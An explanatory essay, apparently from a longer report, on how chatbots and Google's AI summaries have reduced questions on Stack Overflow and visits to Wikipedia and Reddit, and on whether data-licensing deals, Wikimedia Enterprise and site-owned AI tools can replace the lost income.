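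AI discourages beginners, and so does getting no answer to their questions. On the Ethereum site, 62.8% of questions from members with the lowest reputation got an answer within 24 hours, compared with 69.4% of those from members with the highest. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* found this gap in every year it covered. Answered questions got their answers about equally fast whoever asked, so the disadvantage for beginners is that more of their questions get no reply. Beginners may write worse questions, but a person who gets no reply still has little reason to come back.

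The pipeline argument is weakest in assuming that experts start by asking questions. Many regular answerers may have arrived already skilled, wanting to show their skill or to help, and a chatbot wouldn't have diverted them. Even people who started by asking might have become experts without the site. A programmer who learns from an AI model for three years could join later with plenty to contribute, though it is less clear why someone with no history on the site would bother.

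Researchers could settle part of this now with Stack Overflow's records. They could take everyone who joined between 2008 and 2015, record whether each person's first post was a basic question, an advanced question or an answer, and count the useful answers each wrote over the next ten years. The comparison has to start with all the newcomers because, even if most top answerers once asked something easy, so did most people who never returned. It should also include deleted posts, because beginners may have left after moderators removed their questions.

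If many of the site's experts turn out to have got their start through basic questions, the next step is to follow the people who joined after 2022. If the pipeline argument is right, experts will run short first in subjects like Python, where beginners moved to AI earliest, and later in obscure subjects. But experts take years to develop. People who joined in 2023 won't have a ten-year record until 2033, and at the current rate there may be too few of them to study. Researchers could also use records from GitHub, where programmers publish code, to check whether the missing newcomers are contributing elsewhere.

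### Harder questions on a smaller site

Li and Sharma call a question novel if its tags, the subject labels that members attach, have never appeared together. After ChatGPT's release, questions with existing tag combinations fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. By the seventh month, 40.9% of questions were novel, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Sharma concludes that people still have a role when a problem hasn't been solved before.

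Most of that increase in share came from the drop in routine questions. The percentages imply that without ChatGPT there would have been about 79,600 routine and 42,900 novel questions a month, so 35% would have been novel. With ChatGPT, the share is 39%, and it would have been 38% even if the number of novel questions had not grown.

A question with a new combination of tags isn't necessarily hard, either. When a company releases a new tool, the first person to ask how to install it alongside Python has combined two tags in a new way.

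*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* measures difficulty more directly and over a longer period. It uses an AI model to sort 54,600 randomly sampled questions, mainly about Python, into three levels. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release. Advanced questions rose from 15% around the release, slightly above their earlier average, to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex, with more branches and loops, though some of it may be AI-written code that users couldn't fix.

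If those shares hold for the whole site, Stack Overflow received roughly 36,500 basic and 16,400 advanced questions in November 2022, but only about 280 basic and 2,240 advanced in December 2025. Basic questions fell by 99% and advanced ones by 86%. The rise in novel questions that Li and Sharma found can't have lasted, because the site received only 4,166 questions in December 2025. Even if all of them were novel, that was 90% fewer than the 42,900 novel questions it would once have received in a month. In early 2023 AI drew away the easy questions and left the hard ones, but by late 2025 most of both had gone, whether because of AI or the shrinking community.

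The same paper reports that the fall in easy questions was almost entirely in subjects with plenty of training data, but its estimates don't support so strong a claim. After the release, the share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week among the most common tags and 0.11 points among the rarest. The figure for rare tags isn't statistically significant, but those tags make up only about 0.2% of all tag uses, so there is very little data on them. Basic questions about obscure tools may have declined almost as quickly.

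People's accounts of their own habits fit the early pattern better than the later one. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people in English and Chinese and interviewed 11 current users of knowledge communities. Respondents used AI because it was convenient, although they were less confident in its accuracy. They still turned to communities for questions that were complex or ambiguous, or where trust mattered. Pang and colleagues recruited partly on Reddit and Zhihu, so people who had given up on such sites had little chance of taking part.

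The survey also suggests that members disagree about what to do. Those who contributed most seemed to favour strict rules and labels for AI text, or no AI at all, while those who mostly read were more inclined to let the better service win. As a compromise, some interviewees proposed that people work on problems privately with AI and then publish the checked solutions, which would keep adding new fixes to the archive. But people who already had their fix would have to spend time writing it up for strangers, and Stack Overflow would not allow them to paste in the AI's text.

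### Are the answers any better?

The average quality of questions can rise even if nobody writes better ones. Suppose a site receives 60 poor questions, each worth a score of 2, and 40 good ones, each worth a 6. The average is 3.6. If people take 45 of the poor questions to a chatbot instead, the average rises to 4.9, but the only gain for readers is having fewer poor questions to look through.

*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate this effect from real improvement. It estimates that ChatGPT cut questions on Stack Overflow by 14% on average, and by 28% by May 2023, and that the lost questions were mostly simple and mediocre ones. But question quality rose by more than the loss of those questions could explain, possibly because people used ChatGPT to rule out the obvious causes and then asked about what was left. The changes were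 strongest among inexperienced users, and the site kept fewer members and attracted fewer new ones. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (Helic and Santos, 2025) similarly found questions becoming longer and more complex while contributions fell faster.

Better questions don't guarantee better answers, and the quality of answers is harder to measure. Whether an answer is accepted depends on the asker's opinion and on how many other answers it competes with. An asker can accept only one answer, so the acceptance rate can reach 100% when one person replies but only a third when three do. Kim and colleagues found that competition fell after the release, which could explain some of the rise in experts' acceptance rate. Habitual askers also faced less competition, which makes the drop in their acceptance rate harder to explain.

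Votes have a similar weakness because they depend on how many people visit the page, so an excellent answer from 2026 will probably score below a decent one from 2012. Waiting time is easier to interpret. Du and colleagues found that the median wait for a first answer rose by two to five hours in all three groups of sites, including Cooking and Travel, so the delay isn't confined to subjects that AI answers well. Harder questions also take longer to answer, even when the same number of experts is available.

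A fair test of answer quality would take random samples of questions from before and after 2022 and match them by subject and difficulty. Programmers who don't know the dates would then run the code in the answers and check whether it solved the problem. Unanswered questions would have to count as failures, because otherwise a site where two experts answered ten questions perfectly and ignored the other ninety would get a perfect score.

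## What happens when search engines and chatbots stop sending readers?

Wikipedia can lose readers to chatbots, even though it has no question-askers to lose, and most of its editors and small donors started as readers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites industry estimates that search engines supply 70% to 80% of the visits that reach Wikipedia from other sites. A change to Google's results page can therefore affect Wikipedia's traffic more than anything its editors do.

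### From reader to editor or donor

Suppose a student looks up a volcano and notices that the article gives the wrong year for its last eruption. She corrects it, and a week later adds a sentence about the lava. Another reader sees a banner asking for money and gives five dollars. The better article then attracts more readers, and a few of them edit or donate too.

Suppose, for illustration, that one visit in 100,000 leads to somebody's first edit. If Wikipedia lost 100 million visits a month, it would then lose 1,000 new editors a month. The rate is probably lower than average for the visits that AI takes away, because someone who only wants a volcano's height can get it from a summary and probably wouldn't have read far enough to find an error to correct. If the lost visits are half as likely as the average visit to produce an editor, an 8% fall in visits reduces the number of new editors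 by only 4%.

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation announced a fall in readership and warned that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content", and fewer people may donate. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the warning.

### The paradox of reuse

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles, but the more widely other services reuse them, the less reason people have to visit the site where volunteers maintain them. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) credits the term "paradox of reuse" for this problem to Dario Taraborelli, a former head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation. *Wikipedia Text Reuse* (2018) warned before today's chatbots existed that reuse deprives the encyclopedia of potential new editors.

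Early evidence was mixed on whether links from other sites bring Wikipedia more readers. *TWikiL* (2022), a paper presenting a collection of Wikipedia links from Twitter, summarises research by Vincent, Johnson and Hecht, who found that Reddit and Stack Overflow posts linking to Wikipedia attracted a lot of attention. They estimated that Wikipedia's content was worth $1.7 million in advertising to the two sites, but found no matching rise in Wikipedia's page views or edits. The paper also summarises work by Moyer and colleagues, who found that links on r/todayilearned, a subreddit for surprising facts, did bring articles more views.

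A link at least gives readers an easy way to reach the article. A chatbot may repeat information from Wikipedia without naming the source, so its users may not know there is an article to read or correct.

### What Google's summaries did to Wikipedia

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results, with links to a few sources. Google made them standard for American users in May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan of the University of Washington estimated how many visits English Wikipedia lost because of the summaries. They compared visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the German versions, and did the same for a similar number of articles with French versions. Google had not yet launched the feature in Germany or France.

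Their data, which the Foundation publishes, show how many readers reached each article directly from a search engine each month. They cover thirteen months from December 2023, five before the launch and eight after. In simplified form, the model is

search visits = article's usual level × month's general level × e^*β*,

where *β* applies only to English articles from May 2024 onwards. The first term allows for the fact that English articles have more readers, and the second for anything that affects both languages, such as school holidays. Against German, *β* was −0.0561, which means a fall of 5.45%. Against French, the fall was 4.82%. Averaging the two, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

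An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, gave a fall of 15%, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) repeated that figure in May. The earlier version used total page views, compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and measured the change in number of views rather than in percentages. The average English article lost 242 views a day, compared with 21 in the other languages, but the English articles had started with nearly ten times as many views. In percentage terms the falls were 17% and 14%, a gap of less than 4%. The revised estimate of about 5% is much more believable.

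The estimate is still somewhat fragile. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant effect when they pretended that the launch had happened two months early, which is reassuring. They also tested whether the result would hold if the languages had drifted apart for other reasons. The effect remained clear with a drift up to 40% as large as the biggest one before the launch for German, and 35% for French, so a drift half as large could leave no clear effect. A comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 16.5%, using only data from before August 2024, when Google launched the feature in Japan. The direction is consistent, but the size depends a lot on the comparison language.

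The 5% average also includes many searches that AI Overviews could not have affected, because the reader lived outside the United States or Google showed no summary. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* describes a randomised experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%. If Wikipedia's readers reacted the same way, a 5% average loss would mean that Google showed a summary for about one in eight of the searches that would otherwise have led them to Wikipedia.

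That share has probably changed since 2024. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found summaries on 13.7% of trending searches in March and April 2026, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. People often go to Wikipedia with a question, so the current loss could well be larger than 5%.

### Google's objection

*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as the measure. Referral counts miss some search visits because browsers and apps don't always pass on where a visitor came from. But missing referrals that affect all three languages equally cancel out, so they would bias the estimate only if they became more common for English articles than for German or French ones after April 2024.

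Referral counts can also understate the damage. Roughly 40% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from readers following links from one article to the next. When a search visit disappears, so do the clicks that would have followed it, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan count only the first page of each visit.

Pew Research Center studied 68,879 searches by 900 American adults and found that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without. EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise* reports that Google responded by calling the methods of such studies flawed. Google also said that total clicks to websites had held steady over the year, and that more of them were "quality clicks", after which people don't immediately return to the results.

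Total clicks could hold steady while Wikipedia loses visits, if people search more often or click on other sites instead. The claim about quality is easier to test. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that an update to Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no measurable difference in how long people stayed on a site or how often they went back to the search page, so the lost clicks seem to have been of ordinary quality.

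Google also argues that its summaries send readers to the sources they cite. Wikipedia is a good test of this claim because it is among the most frequently cited sources. Clicks on those citations count as search visits, so the 5% already accounts for any gain from them. The study doesn't measure the benefit to searchers, such as the time saved by someone who learns the volcano's height in two seconds.

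### Robots in the readership figures

In May 2025, Wikipedia's human readership appeared to rise unusually fast, with much of the extra traffic coming from Brazil. Many of these readers turned out to be bots that had imitated people to avoid detection. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* links the growth in this disguised traffic to AI companies' demand for fresh data.

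Bots disguised as people can hide a fall in readership. If human views drop from 1,000 to 920 while 100 bot views are counted as human, the total rises to 1,020. The Wikimedia Foundation improved its bot detection and reclassified its traffic from March to August 2025. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that the corrected figures showed about 8% fewer human page views than in the same months of 2024. Any disguised bots still counted in the 2024 figures would make this decline look larger than it was.

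Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion automated views of Wikipedia in 2025. That is nearly half the average number of human views per year over the past decade, which was about 185 billion, or 508 million a day.

The decline continued after August. Human views of the English edition late in 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), an interview with Bernadette Meehan, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief executive. In April 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reported further declines in page views and in visits from Google, alongside "unprecedented increases in bot traffic". In its draft plan for the coming year, the Foundation described this shift as structural rather than temporary.

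Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, writes in *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) that page views have fallen by 9% since 2016 while the internet has grown by 83%. Readership has therefore halved relative to the size of the internet. But if views fell by 8% in 2025 alone, they must have been almost flat for most of the decade before that.

Outside estimates look worse. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* reports that monthly visits to Wikipedia fell 22.7% between March 2022 and March 2025, based on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. A visit can include several page views, so the two measures need not match, but the Foundation's own server records deserve more trust. Similarweb's data do show that the decline extends beyond Wikipedia, as traffic fell at 36 of the 50 information sites that DataReportal examined.

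It is unclear how much of the 8% is due to AI. The Foundation also blames social platforms, where many younger people now look things up. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on people who started using language models, which found no apparent effect on Wikipedia in 2023. This suggests that summaries in search mattered more than chatbots, at least at first. Digiday's *AI platforms are driving more traffic* reports that search visits to 1,000 sites fell from 12 billion in June 2024 to 11.2 billion a year later, and that visits from AI services grew too little to make up for the loss.

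### Articles that ChatGPT could replace

Site-wide averages can hide changes in individual articles. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that didn't. If people were using ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia, the similar articles should have lost more readers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

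They did, among both older and recently created articles. Among the recent articles, the similar ones also lost more edits, though with much less statistical certainty. Among older articles, any effect on edits was too small to distinguish from chance.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that readers and editors want different things. Most readers have a quick factual question, which a chatbot can answer. Many editors write because they enjoy it or feel they owe something to others, and those reasons can still hold when fewer people are reading. Some may become discouraged when the audience shrinks, as editors outside mainland China did when the government blocked Chinese Wikipedia. An old article may also need little work, so there are few edits to lose.

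The comparison can't measure ChatGPT's total effect on Wikipedia. If every article lost a tenth of its readers to ChatGPT, articles that resemble its answers would lose the same share as those that don't, and the method would detect no effect. Articles that resemble a chatbot's answers are probably also the easiest for Google to summarise, so Google's summaries could have caused some of the later loss.

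### Have the editors and donors left?

The fall in donations that the loop predicts has not appeared. The Foundation's audited accounts show total income of about $155 million in the year to June 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT, and about $185 million two years later. Some of the increase came from investments, but there is no sign that donors are leaving. *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*, a newsletter from the consultancy Beutler Ink, describes the 2024–25 tax filings as rosy too. The July 2026 interview with Meehan gave the Foundation's budget as $208.6 million.

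These figures are not yet a good test of the prediction. The 2024–25 accounts end in June 2025, only a few months into the decline that the Foundation reported that October. The appeals of late 2025, which fewer readers would have seen, belong to the next year's accounts.

There is also no good evidence so far of a general fall in editing. The same interview mentions nearly 250,000 volunteer editors, who make 324 edits a minute. This figure can't be compared with the 144,120 people who had edited English Wikipedia in the month before the barnstar experiment to show that the community has grown, because such counts depend on how Wikipedia treats people who edit without registering, and it has recently begun giving them temporary accounts. A count of everyone who made at least one edit is also a poor measure of the much smaller group that does most of the work.

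If the loop is failing, the number of new editors should fall first. Lyu and colleagues offer only indirect evidence of this, because they count edits rather than editors. A better test would group new editors by the first article they edited, leaving out bots and people who came only to advertise something. If AI is reducing the number of new editors, first edits should have fallen most on the articles that lost the most search visits.

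The number of editors also may not simply follow the number of readers. Wikipedia's active editors began to decline after 2007, while its audience was still growing, and Halfaker and colleagues linked the decline to the treatment of newcomers. A friendlier reception could presumably make up for some lost visits. If a tenth fewer people arrive but the share who stay rises from 10% to 12%, the site gains more regular editors than before.

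Disputes unrelated to AI could also reduce editing. More than 1,000 editors have signed a pledge supporting dismissed Foundation staff and their union, according to Beutler Ink, and many have proposed a strike. Anyone who finds a drop in edits for 2026 will have to rule out this dispute as the cause before attributing the drop to AI.

### Reddit's October

Reddit's search referrals fell by more than a million a week on average in October 2026. The decline began in the third quarter and sped up towards its end. EconoTimes reports that logged-out website visitors accounted for most of the loss, although it also affected members and app users. In the United States, daily users had already fallen 5% between the second and third quarters.

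The company warned that its daily audience of 130 million could fall by a "low-double-digit percentage" in the fourth quarter. That fits the referral figure if the daily audience shrinks by another million people each week. Over a thirteen-week quarter, it would lose 13 million people, or 10%.

Steve Huffman attributed the October decline mainly to Google's AI Overviews and its chatbot-style search, AI Mode. He said that AI Mode "does not drive traffic, not for us and not to anybody", but Reddit has not published figures to support that impression. He also mentioned that Google had lowered the ranking of machine-translated pages, which would mainly affect visits from outside the United States. Reddit did not say how much of the decline each cause explained, so it is weaker evidence about AI than the Wikipedia study, which has a comparison group.

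Revenue meanwhile rose 53% from a year earlier. Reddit could lose many visitors without losing much income because logged-in members and app users bring in over 80% of what it earns from its audience. Suppose the other half of the daily audience, 65 million people, brings in the remaining 20%. If 15.6 million of them stop visiting, Reddit loses 12% of its users but less than 5% of its revenue. Higher ad prices could fully offset that lost revenue.

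Advertising revenue growth is slowing, though. According to Rijo, it was 74% in the first quarter of 2026, 64% in the second and 54% in the third. The same percentage growth is harder to sustain after a company doubles in size, so lost search visits didn't necessarily cause the slowdown.

### Why the losses arrive at different speeds

A site funded by ads earns money when a page loads, so it loses revenue as soon as visitors stop coming. Wikipedia has no ads and loses no ad revenue, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate what English Wikipedia's missing visits would be worth to a site with ads. At $9 to $31 per thousand page views, 100 million visits would bring in between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month.

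The Foundation's donations depend on how many people see an appeal, what share of them give, and how much they give. If 8% fewer people see the banner but the same share give and the average gift rises from $11 to $12, the total stays about the same. The Foundation can also write to people who gave last year, whether or not they still visit. Donors who now get most of their facts from a chatbot may keep giving for years out of habit or gratitude, but people who have only ever used a chatbot won't have formed that habit.

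The Foundation's costs rise before its donations fall. Automated scrapers account for nearly a third of its most demanding traffic, and in mid-2026 it could block only about 30% of the requests it considered abusive. It can charge companies that use its paid data service, but it has to block other bots or bear the cost of serving them.

The number of regular editors changes most slowly. Suppose 80% of them stay from one year to the next, and newcomers normally replace the rest. If the number of newcomers falls by 8% and stays at that level, the site has 1.6% fewer regulars after a year and 5.4% fewer after five. The first-year drop is easy to mistake for ordinary variation, so the steady numbers of 2026 could mean either a healthy community or the start of a long decline.

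Reddit's investors can react sooner. They sold shares as soon as the company warned of a smaller audience, while revenue was still rising. That gives management a strong reason to act quickly, even if it means something as risky as making people log in to read. The Foundation has more time to find a remedy, but Wikipedia's experienced editors take years to train, and the Foundation can't hire replacements when it finally notices a shortage.

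## Can owners replace lost traffic with income from AI?

An AI company that takes readers away from a site may still pay the owner for the text, which could replace some of the lost advertising income or donations. But the company will pay only for what it can't easily get for free, and much of the text on these sites is free.

### What an AI company buys

A company that wants its chatbot to fix the decoding error can train a model on Stack Overflow's old answers. The model learns the fix along with millions of others and never needs to consult the page again. Old answers don't help with an error in software released last month, so the chatbot has to look up recent posts before it replies, a technique called grounding. The company needs those posts soon after people write them.

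The company could collect both kinds of text with scrapers, programs that copy web pages automatically. But scrapers easily miss later corrections and stop working when a site changes its layout, and owners try to block them. A paid feed delivers posts in a fixed format, with votes, dates and edits. A contract also lowers the buyer's legal risk, because an owner can't easily sue over a use it has sold.

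| What the company buys | What it is for | What happens if members stop posting |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Training models | It keeps much of its value but goes out of date |
| Live feed | Answering questions about recent products and events | It loses nearly all its value |
| Reliable access | Avoiding blocked requests and repair work | There is little new to fetch |
| Legal safety | Avoiding lawsuits over copying | It still matters for the archive |

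Most of these uses came up on Reddit's July earnings call (Reddit, 2026), where Steve Huffman told analysts that AI companies use the site's posts for training, for grounding, as a search index and to teach models "how to talk". He also said that the site held 26 billion posts and comments, 1 billion of them added since the first quarter, which is growth of 4% in about three months. Stack Overflow has about 24 million questions, and at September's rate of 969 a month it would add 0.05% in a year. A company that already has both archives therefore has a much stronger reason to keep paying Reddit than Stack Overflow.

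Suppose a buyer values a site's archive at $20 million and each year's new posts at $5 million. It might pay up to $25 million for the first year. At renewal it already has models trained on the archive, so it will pay only for the new posts. If members now write a tenth as much, those posts may be worth $500,000. Scarcity could raise the value of each post, especially if the remaining ones cover problems no model can solve, but each would have to become ten times as valuable to make up for the 90% fall in their number.

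An owner can protect itself by charging again for each new model or by requiring the buyer to delete its copy when the contract ends. These terms work better for Reddit than for Stack Overflow, whose share-alike licence lets anyone keep the archive.

### How much Reddit earns

Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in January 2024, and OpenAI followed that May. The deals were worth about $60 million and $70 million a year, respectively, according to press reports. Besides the cash, Reddit got access to both companies' AI models, and OpenAI agreed to advertise on the site.

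Reddit includes licensing in a line called "other revenue", which came to $43 million in the second quarter of 2026. As a share of total revenue, that is

$43 million ÷ $805 million ≈ 5.3%.

The line also includes sales of gold and of Premium, a subscription that removes ads. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here's What I Got Epically Wrong About Reddit* (2025) describes the line as mainly licensing, and two rough estimates support this. If press reports are right, Google and OpenAI together pay $32.5 million a quarter, or about three-quarters of the line. The second estimate uses other revenue in 2023, before either deal, which was about 2% of $804 million, or $4 million a quarter. If everything except licensing has stayed at that level, licensing now brings in about $39 million a quarter. By both estimates, licensing supplies between 4% and 5% of Reddit's revenue.

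| Quarter | Other revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $36 million | 7% | 6.2% |
| April to June 2026 | $43 million | 24% | 5.3% |
| July to September 2026 | $48 million | 35% | 5.4% |

Other revenue is growing faster than it was, as Rijo notes, but advertising has grown even faster, so other revenue is a smaller share of the total than it was a year ago.

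Whether income from AI could make up for lost traffic depends on which visitors leave. In the earlier example, Reddit lost 15.6 million logged-out visitors and a little under 5% of its revenue, or roughly $43 million a quarter. Reddit already receives about that much in "other revenue", so it would have to nearly double that income to cover a new loss of the same size.

Licensing may matter more to profit than to revenue, because sending another company a copy of the posts costs very little. If the whole $43 million had been profit, it would have equalled about 17% of the quarter's $253 million net profit. That is an upper limit, because it doesn't subtract tax or the cost of lawyers and the engineers who maintain the feed.

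### The deal that didn't come

Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July 2026, the day after it published its second-quarter results. This was the stock's worst day since the company went public. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributes the fall to investors' disappointment that Reddit had announced no new licensing agreement.

The shares closed at $140.67, down from about $178. Across some 207 million shares, including those promised to staff, the fall cut the company's value by around $7.7 billion. At the second quarter's rate, the company would need 45 years to collect that much in other revenue. Either investors had been expecting far larger deals, or they were worried about something else too. The missing deal was probably only part of the reason, because on the call the evening before, the analyst Rich Greenfield told Huffman that the shares were already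 falling over what investors saw as "a user problem" in the United States.

An analyst on the same call expected renewals in early 2027, but Huffman would not give a date. When Greenfield asked whether Reddit might stop licensing to Google and OpenAI altogether, Huffman answered that "the range of outcomes is wide". He also said there were other buyers. According to The Straits Times, Reddit's executives also want chatbots to name Reddit as a source and send people to the site. New regular users could be worth as much as a higher fee. At the third-quarter average revenue of $6.87 per daily user, 1.5 million of them would bring in about $10 million a quarter.

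Google is difficult to bargain with because it also sends sites their readers. It has used the same crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, for ordinary search results and for AI Overviews, so a site that blocks the crawler to protect its text also disappears from search. Huffman told analysts that Reddit treats training, search links and AI Overviews as separate decisions, but it can separate them only if Google agrees. Falling referrals, however, leave Reddit with less to lose if it refuses a deal.

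### Stack Overflow without the questions

Stack Overflow has moved much further from its original business than Reddit has. In 2024 it began selling access to its questions and answers, with Google Cloud and OpenAI among the first customers. ITPro also names Microsoft as a partner and reports that companies can get the data through the marketplaces of software firms such as Snowflake and Databricks. In its announcement of the Snowflake arrangement, Stack Overflow promises "proper attribution" for the members who wrote the posts but doesn't mention paying them.

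In November 2025, Stack Overflow renamed its private software for employers from Stack Overflow for Teams to Stack Internal. It now presents the product partly as a source of reliable company knowledge for AI agents. Prashanth Chandrasekar, the chief executive, told ITPro that engineering teams at more than 25,000 organisations use it. Most of them must be small customers or pay nothing. Even if all $189 million of Stack Overflow and GoodHabitz's combined revenue last year had come from Stack Internal, the average organisation would have paid less than $7,600.

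Press reports have put Stack Overflow's own revenue at about $115 million. The summary of the accounts from Prosus can't confirm that, because it gives one figure for both companies, but the number is plausible. Stock Analysis' *Prosus N.V. (JSE:PRX)* lists Prosus's revenue from education technology, the category that held the two companies, as $148 million in the year to March 2024 and $170 million a year later. The first figure was 10.45% higher than the year before, which implies

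$148 million ÷ 1.1045 ≈ $134 million

in the year to March 2023. Stack Overflow's $94 million was 70% of that. If its share stayed the same, it earned about $119 million in the year to March 2025, close to the reported $115 million. Prosus attributes most of the following year's growth of $19 million to Stack Overflow, so starting from $115 million, its revenue would have reached somewhere between $125 million and $134 million.

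Stack Overflow's revenue therefore probably rose by at least 20% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of questions asked each year fell by more than 90% from its 2022 level. But the business is only slightly profitable. Together with GoodHabitz, it made $3 million last year before interest and tax, on Prosus's adjusted measure. Prosus also wrote off $482 million in goodwill and other assets, mainly on these two companies. A company's value can fall sharply even as its sales rise, because it depends on what a buyer expects the company to earn later.

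Chandrasekar says that people who call Stack Overflow dead know only the public site, not the business. He has a point about the business, since Stack Internal doesn't depend on public posts. But for the same reason, its income doesn't guarantee that the company will keep hiring people to look after a forum that gets a thousand questions a month.

Data licensing gives Stack Overflow a better reason to care about public questions, though not necessarily a strong one. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer interviewed by ITPro, thinks the site's main value is now as training data. He reads GitHub discussions instead, where maintainers answer questions about their software. An AI company that wants fresh text about new software can look there too, so Stack Overflow can't charge much for its small, replaceable supply of new text.

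### Charging for Wikipedia

Anyone may copy Wikipedia for free, and the Wikimedia Foundation publishes complete copies for that purpose. Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Foundation started in 2021, therefore charges for delivery and support. Paying customers get changes to articles almost as soon as editors make them, in a format that software can read easily. They also get technical support and a guarantee that the service will be available. A free version has tighter limits.

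If a search company needed four engineers, at $250,000 each a year, to keep its own copy of Wikipedia accurate and up to date, it might pay up to $1 million a year for a service that does the same job. It wouldn't pay $10 million, however much the articles are worth to its users, because it could hire the engineers instead. The Foundation can't withhold the articles to prevent this.

Google became Wikimedia Enterprise's first paying customer in 2022. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. Enterprise took in about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, just under 2% of the Foundation's income, and around $8 million the following year, or about 4%.

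That is fast growth, but it wouldn't cover a serious fall in donations. If the Foundation's income of roughly $209 million fell by 8%, in line with readership, it would lose about $17 million, or twice what Enterprise brought in. Enterprise could grow if the Foundation got better at blocking aggressive scrapers, because more companies would then have to pay or scrape more slowly.

The Foundation has also said that Enterprise should not supply more than 30% of its total revenue, and that it will not sell anyone exclusive content. Both limits protect editors from a large customer that might try to influence the articles. A commercial owner would be unlikely to accept the revenue cap. The cap has not yet cost the Foundation any income, because Enterprise's revenue is still far below it.

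### Owners with chatbots of their own

An owner can also use AI to answer readers' questions on its own site and keep the advertising money. Reddit Answers, launched in December 2024, summarizes what members have written about a question and links to their discussions. MarketBeat (2026) reports that about 80 million people searched Reddit each week in the last quarter of 2025, and that Answers received about 15 million queries.

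Huffman told investors in July that "People don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit." Yet he also praised the progress of Answers, which summarizes Reddit. These positions can be consistent if readers go on from the summary to the discussions. If they read only the summary, commenters lose votes and thanks, just as they do when Google supplies it.

Whether Reddit Answers gains or loses readers for contributors depends on what people would have used instead. Suppose 100 people ask Answers which dishwasher lasts, and ten of them go on to open a discussion. If all 100 would otherwise have read the discussion, its writers lose 90 readers. If they would have asked an outside chatbot that sent only one of them to Reddit, the writers gain nine. Reddit could measure the effect by switching Answers off for a random group of users and comparing how often they open discussions, vote and comment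 with how often other users do.

Reddit also plans to put ads on its search page. Jen Wong, the chief operating officer, described a format that shows products from several shops together, beside searches for a particular kind of product. Someone who asks about dishwashers could then see a summary of dishwasher owners' complaints next to a row of dishwashers for sale. Selling such ads gives a platform's owner a reason to make the summary milder than the complaints, even if nobody at Reddit intends to do so.

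A site can use AI without taking readers away from its members. Huffman said that Reddit's main feed recommends only posts from the past week, although parenting advice and book reviews stay useful for much longer. A better recommendation model could bring new readers to old posts, where they could vote and reply. Contributors would keep the recognition they tend to lose when AI summarizes their posts.

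In 2025, Stack Overflow introduced AI Assist, which answers programmers in conversation, drawing on the site's archive and an AI model. The site still forbids members to post AI-written answers. It is reasonable to treat a labelled AI tool differently from a person who passes off AI text as their own. But the tool may reduce the supply of new public answers it needs to stay current, because programmers whose problems it solves won't post questions.

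Quora keeps its AI product, Poe, more separate from its question-and-answer site. Poe opened to the public in 2023. It sells subscriptions to models from many developers and lets people build their own bots. In January 2024, Quora raised $75 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and said it expected to use most of the money to pay bot creators. Someone who can explain tax rules may now earn more by building a tax bot on Poe than by answering tax questions on Quora. If good answerers make that switch, the public loses the pages they would have written, even though Quora still benefits from their skill.

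### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a California state court in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic had trained on members' posts without a licence, and that Anthropic's bots had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Reddit relies chiefly on its user agreement, which forbids commercial use of its content without permission. It also argues that members lose a protection when their posts are taken without a contract, because licensed companies are notified when members delete posts and must remove them.

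Anthropic denies the claims. It had the case moved to a federal court, arguing that Reddit's complaint was essentially about copying, which is a matter for copyright law. Treating the case that way would be a serious problem for Reddit, because its members own the copyright in what they write. In May 2024 a federal judge dismissed the first version of a suit by the social network X against the scraping company Bright Data, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. Reddit wants the state court to treat its case as an ordinary dispute over a contract and the use of its servers.

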